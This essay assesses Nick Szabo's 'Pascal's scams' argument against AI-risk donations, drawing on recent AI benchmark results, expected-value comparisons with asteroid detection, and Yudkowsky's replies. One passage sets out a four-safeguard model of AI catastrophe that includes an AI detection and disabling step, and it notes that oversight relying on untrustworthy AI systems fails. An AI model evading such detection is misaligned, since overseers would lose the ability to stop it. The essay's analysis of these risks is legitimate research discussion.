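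The discussion then digressed to how many highly intelligent lawyers there have ever been. Szabo complained that people were reading him carelessly and said he would stop posting there, though he answered Dai once more. He would not estimate the chance of making computers as secure as good ciphers, but thought it was at least a clear goal for which people could gather evidence.

Cryptography was the one field where Dai thought defenders did well, but in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This doesn't refute Szabo, because particular ciphers can fail even if one-way functions exist.

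### What has happened since

Szabo's forecast that specialised programs would easily beat general ones is easier to check. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, systems that Google DeepMind had built specially for mathematics performed at the silver-medal standard. A year later, a version of its general model, Gemini, reached the gold-medal standard. This should not have happened if Szabo was right, especially in mathematics, a field that strongly favours specialised programs.

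Theoretical physics provides a broader test. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in different areas. A leading expert could typically solve one in a day or less, but the team doubts that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general model with ordinary tools for searching the literature and running code, solved 49, for less than $3 each on average. Several of its answers looked wrong at first because the experts' own solutions contained mistakes.

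The result also counts against Szabo's 2011 claim that almost everything in a source like Wikipedia was "nearly meaningless" to a computer. Without web access, Astra solved 46 of the 50 problems, many of which depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

Solving these problems means extending known techniques, and the answers are easy to check. Chandra and colleagues think current agents are bad at choosing problems and at changing direction when one proves too hard, so physicists still have to guide them. Astra was also competing with human specialists, since no specialised program could do all this work. When it needed a specialised program, it could write one, as Dai had said a general AI would. One of the problems, about black holes, requires finding an earlier paper on a five-dimensional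 version, adapting its equations to four dimensions and writing a script to solve them numerically.

Robots are a harder case for general models, because controlling a body seems like a job for a specialised system. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. One of the models was GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of the model that solved the physics problems. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, ranks two general language models above every specialised system across a range of robot-control benchmarks.

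Szabo could still find some support in the success of specialized systems. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a specialized controller already trained for the purpose. Chess programs are still clearly better at chess than general models, and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, made its great advance by concentrating on that one problem. A general model that needs a strong chess move or a protein's shape would probably do best to run one of these programs.

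Szabo was right that specialised algorithms would remain valuable, but wrong that they would leave no use for a general system. He expected each field to have a different system for choosing its algorithms, but closely related versions of one general model now choose and write them in fields as different as black-hole physics and housework.

This also weakens his hope that the dangers would arrive one algorithm at a time. By Playground's measure, the abilities of the best robot software grew 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months, mainly because of two new general models. Even then, the best system could reliably complete only 43% of the tasks on five long-running benchmarks. But performance on precision tasks, which had not measurably improved for a year, rose sharply in the same three months. If one new model can improve at many tasks at once,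 people who rely on learning from each specialised program in turn will get less warning.

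## Replies that the risk is not small

Many people who work on AI risk think Szabo's argument doesn't apply to them, because they consider an AI catastrophe fairly likely. But a donor also needs to know the chance that her donation prevents one. Both numbers are in dispute, and she may have good or poor evidence for either.

The chance of catastrophe can be much larger than the chance that one donation prevents it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and all AI safety work together would reduce it to 9%. A donor who pays for one ten-thousandth of that work reduces the risk by about 1 in a million. So someone who calls the risk large and someone who calls the donation a long shot can both be right. If the 10% is a guess, the 1 in a million is even less certain, because it also depends on a guess about how much the work achieves.

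### The quarrel over donations

In *[LINK] Nick Szabo*, a defender of the Singularity Institute called the charge a "terrible misrepresentation". The defender wrote that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had explicitly rejected Pascalian reasons for donating and had argued that the risks were "quite probable". A critic answered that Yudkowsky, when last asked, had refused to give a probability or a date. That refusal makes it hard to tell how far he and Szabo disagreed, but it is not the same as asking for money on the basis of a tiny probability.

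Another participant pointed out that the Institute's confidence doesn't settle what anyone else should think. A reader may find the argument for a high probability weak and assign a very low one herself. If the Institute's supporters then appeal to the size of the stakes, she faces a Pascalian bet, even though they don't. Szabo replied "Indeed". So the defender was probably right about what the Institute's staff believed, but Szabo was writing for people who didn't share that belief.

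The critics also argued that a donation has to make the difference between success and failure. One compared the Institute to a rotten-looking egg in a basket of good-looking ones. The donation would matter only if all the good-looking eggs were rotten and the rotten-looking one was fresh. A supporter replied that there were no other eggs, because nobody else cared about the danger. The critics took this as a sign that the enterprise was probably not worthwhile.

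Gwern, who had pressed Szabo in 2011, found it curious that donors should withhold their money whether or not other groups were working on the same problem. He had a point, because if learning that other groups work on it would lower the estimated value of a donation, learning that nobody else does must raise it. The current estimate has to be the average of those two possible estimates, weighted by how likely each is. A critic can consistently think a donation is worth little in both cases, but can't treat both findings as reasons to lower the estimate.

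One participant suggested that a better way to judge the money was to compare the odds of a hostile AI if the Institute had little funding with the odds if it had a lot. If the odds were 10% and 9.9%, the extra funding would remove a tenth of a percentage point of risk. Nobody in 2012 had good evidence for either figure. A supporter argued that this ignorance shouldn't count as evidence of failure. Physicists know enough to rule out a perpetual motion machine before anyone builds it, but nobody knew anything comparable about Friendly AI. That is a fair answer to people who thought the work hopeless, but it doesn't show that the work had a good chance of succeeding.

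### Chance per dollar

Another commenter in *[LINK] Nick Szabo* thought that "some nonzero chance" of preventing a disaster was never enough, and that an effort had to offer a "chance per cost better than the alternatives". If human survival is enormously valuable because of all the people who might live later, then preventing extinction by asteroid is just as valuable as preventing extinction by machines. That value cancels out when the two are compared, so it can't make up for a small probability. This also avoids the question of how much value to give such extreme outcomes, which troubled the participant who wanted to divide resources among several priorities.

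The commenter pointed out that a search costing roughly $100 million had already found more than 90% of the largest asteroids, which together pose a risk of about 1 in a million per century. If people could deflect any asteroid they found on a collision course, and if an impact would otherwise have ended humanity, the search reduced the century's risk of extinction by about

0.9 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1 in a million

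An AI programme of the same cost would have to reduce the century's risk by about as much to be equally cost-effective. If the AI risk is 10%, the programme has to remove only one part in 100,000 of it. That rises to one part in 10,000 if the risk is 1%, and to nearly all of it if the risk is 1 in a million. A large risk therefore strengthens the case for donating, because removing even a small fraction of it is worth a lot.

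The asteroid figure is generous. If engineers could deflect only half of the dangerous asteroids, the search would be worth half as much, and the AI programme would have to achieve only half as much to match it. The search would be worth even less if some people would survive an impact. Most of the searching is also done. The tenth of large asteroids still missing carry a risk of about 1 in 10 million per century, so spending another $100 million to find them could reduce the risk by at most that much. The commenter also mentioned biosecurity and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are probably stronger competitors for additional funding, but their effects are much harder to estimate.

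The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill suggest that it is plausible to give at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI. Another philosopher, David Thorstad, quotes the passage in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). Their figure works out at 1 in a million for $100 million, the same rate as the asteroid search. But unlike the asteroid figure, which comes from a record of past impacts, theirs is a judgement about something that has never happened. If their estimate is a hundred times too high, the money would be better spent elsewhere.

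### Yudkowsky's rejection of the wager

Yudkowsky explained his view of Pascalian reasoning in two posts, neither of which mentions Szabo. He wrote *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* in 2009, three years before "Pascal's scams", after a lunch where he said that losing an infinite future would outweigh every finite mistake. Someone asked whether this was a form of Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky had often heard the same question about cryonics, which is freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

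Yudkowsky argued that Pascal's wager fails because the probability that God exists is tiny, and because other gods, no more improbable, might punish the same belief. He did not think the large reward was a flaw in the argument. In his view, critics notice a large reward, remember the wager and conclude that the probability must be tiny without looking at the evidence.

The reply that the risk is not small is a good answer to people who use "Pascal's wager" as a label for anything with high stakes, but a weaker one to Szabo, who starts from the poor evidence rather than the size of the payoff. He also thinks that the least supported scenarios attract the most extreme consequences, but that would be a reason to check the evidence for high-stakes claims more carefully, not to dismiss them unchecked.

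Yudkowsky begins *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013) by warning, much as Szabo does, that anyone who plans a life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff will almost certainly fail. He then tells a story about the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw before anyone else that a nuclear chain reaction might make a bomb possible. Szilard wanted Enrico Fermi to take this seriously, but Fermi thought it only a "remote possibility". When Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by that, Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi answered that ten per cent isn't remote if we may die of it.

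Yudkowsky thinks the lesson of the story is that Fermi's number was too low, although it looks like a success for multiplying a small probability by a large impact. Known physics already suggested that a chain reaction was possible, and only some undiscovered fact could have made it impossible. Yudkowsky suspects that Fermi made up the ten per cent, and would have said one per cent or 1 in 10,000 if he had foreseen Rabi's answer. Szabo complained that an enthusiast can choose a probability high enough to justify almost any expense, but it is just as easy for a sceptic to choose one low enough to ignore.

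One story can't show that Fermi was wrong, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Yudkowsky also chose a case in which the alarming idea proved correct. His other example is Eric Drexler's molecular nanotechnology, which Szabo had listed as a possible Pascal's scam. Yudkowsky expected it to work because known physics allows it. Physics may well allow it, but nobody has built Drexler's machines some forty years after he described them. Knowing that something is possible is not enough to decide whether to worry about it this decade.

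Yudkowsky tests a rule of reasoning by asking whether it would doom a planet that really was in danger. Szabo's tests could, because people who followed them would ignore a real danger if it left little evidence and nobody could afford an experiment before it arrived. But a rule that never misses a real danger will also raise many false alarms, which use up money and attention. Yudkowsky limits these by ignoring tiny probabilities altogether. He argues that if one danger has only a tiny chance of deciding the world's fate, some other danger probably has a larger chance, and people should work on that one.

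In a note added to the 2013 post, he makes an exception for small contributions to large efforts. An extra dollar for any big project raises its chance of success only very slightly. He thinks this is unavoidable, and that it becomes Pascal's wager only if the project as a whole has a tiny chance of working. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that a jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, yet pilots practise for engine failure and few people consider this a case of Pascal's mugging. It also notes that crossing a road once without looking carries perhaps an 8 in a million chance of serious injury, which rises to about 1 in 6 for someone who does it every day for 60 years.

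A probability may look negligible only because somebody has divided a larger one into small parts. This is a good defence of the individual donor if the whole effort works. Airlines know from decades of accident records that training pilots helps. People who fund AI safety have much less evidence, and they can't find out whether the total is large by adding up many small contributions.

### How large the estimates are

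Critics still apply the Pascal label to AI risk, sometimes even to a 1% chance of human extinction. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, the writer Ozy Brennan calls this a mistake. When Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct within a decade, they gave figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. Nobody gave a figure like 1 in a sextillion and then appealed to the septillions of people who might live in the future.

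These answers show that Brennan's acquaintances don't reason as Szabo feared, but they are poor evidence of how large the risk is. Brennan points out that people who conclude that AI will soon kill everyone take jobs trying to prevent it, while those who think it will merely automate programming do something else. Brennan's own guess of the risk is about 1%.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%. The median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Even the lower figure is several thousand times the risk from large asteroids in a century. However, the superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled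 within a few years, and nobody knows how well their skill carries over to a question about 2100.

Brennan points out that 1% is an ordinary number, about the share of people who have red hair. People can measure that share by counting, but Szabo doubted that anyone could tell a 1% risk from a far smaller one, so showing that a 1% risk would matter doesn't answer him. Brennan's better argument compares AI with other technologies. Many AI developers think their work might kill everyone, unlike developers of malaria vaccines. Their opinion is some evidence about the risk, though it can't establish the probability very precisely.

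A simple model shows how easily the number moves. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne proposed in 2025 that humanity has four safeguards against destruction by AI:

- a technical barrier stops AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- people ban the research that would make it so;
- extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity;
- people can reliably detect and disable any AI that does want to destroy humanity.

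Destruction follows only if all four fail, so its probability is the product of four failure probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier safeguards have already failed. If all four are equal, the results are

0.1⁴ = 0.01%

0.5⁴ = 6.25%

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

Changing each input by a factor of 9 changes the answer by a factor of more than 6,500. A person could easily hesitate between 10% and 50% for any one of these safeguards, so an honest estimate of the total might be almost anything.

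In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) shows that the estimated risk can change even for someone who claims no knowledge and gives every safeguard a 50% chance of working. Some methods of overseeing AI rely on other AI systems, so they won't help if nobody has built trustworthy ones. If this applies to half of the methods, oversight has only a 25% chance of succeeding once the third safeguard has failed, and the total risk rises to 0.5³ × 0.75, or about 9.4%. Also removing methods that depend on a ban raises it to 10.4%. Someone could object that the original 50% already allowed for this, since it assumed that the earlier safeguards had failed.

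The estimate can also fall. Grossi considers adding a fifth safeguard for everything nobody has thought of, and if it has a 50% chance of failing, the risk halves to about 3.1%. With four unknown safeguards instead of one, the risk would be 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. Yudkowsky had complained that people can drive down the probability of almost anything by listing all the things that must happen first and leaving out the alternative routes. The same complaint applies to this model, because every new safeguard lowers the risk and the model leaves out dangers that get around several safeguards at once. The safeguards may also interfere with one another. For example, a failed attempt to ban research might leave people with outdated methods for controlling the AI that somebody builds anyway.

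All this supports Szabo's view that such estimates carry little weight, but it gives less support to his view that the risk is tiny. To reach 1 in a million with four equal safeguards, a person has to think that each would fail only about 3% of the time, even after the earlier ones had failed. Alternatively, they could be almost certain that one safeguard would hold. Szabo expected something like the first safeguard to hold, with specialised programs leaving general AI weak and unimportant, but he denied being highly confident of this. The success of general models since then makes near-certainty much harder to justify.

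### Probabilities without new evidence

Some writers do still argue from tiny probabilities. Thorstad quotes a blogger, Bentham's Bulldog, who starts with an estimate that 10⁵² happy people might live in the future and gives it a 0.01% chance of being right. Reducing the odds of extinction by only 1 in 10²⁰ would then be worth

10⁵² × 0.0001 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10²⁸ lives

This is very close to the reasoning Szabo warned against. The defender on LessWrong could fairly say that the Singularity Institute didn't argue this way, but some people do.

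Thorstad describes a "nontrivial probability gambit". When critics say that a bold claim about the future is implausible and poorly supported, its defenders reply that it surely deserves a 1% chance, which is enough when the stakes are so high. His main target is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there. The hypothesis matters because if the risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity would last only about five centuries on average, and surviving this one would make far fewer future lives possible than if the risk fell.

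Thorstad objects that anyone can name more claims of this kind. He offers the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future must listen to Christmas carols forever, and would happily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Many bold claims about the future contradict one another, so most of them must be very improbable, and he wants an argument before he treats any of them as an exception. Szabo had also put the burden of proof on those who make such claims.

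Thorstad adds that using the gambit repeatedly makes the joint probability much smaller. Five independent claims with a 1% chance each have a joint chance of 1 in 10 billion. That would defeat most ordinary arguments, but not the calculation above, because 10²⁸ divided by 10 billion is still 10¹⁸. His objection therefore depends mainly on his other point, that the probabilities may be far lower than 1%.

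The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad had accused of using the gambit, replied in the comments that he had only been explaining how expected value works. Suppose a 99% credible theory values a project at 1, and a rival theory with a 1% chance of being right values it at 1 million. The expected value is about 10,000, nearly all of it from the rival. Showing that the rival is probably false, or that the evidence for it is inconclusive, therefore isn't enough reason to ignore it. But if the rival's chance of being right is 1 in a million, the expected value is only about 2. Yetter-Chappell is right about this logic, but the probability can't be derived from it, as Thorstad points out. Another commenter noticed that they actually disagree about whether the time of perils hypothesis deserves a very low probability.

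The case for worrying about AI doesn't have to depend on this dispute. A 1% chance of killing all of the about 8 billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future people. Thorstad's demand for evidence still applies to the 1%, since he also doubts that anyone has shown that AI is a large near-term danger or that people know how to reduce it. A commenter on Brennan's essay who works in AI safety raised a version of the second doubt, saying that even if the danger is large, a typical person may be able to do vanishingly little about it.
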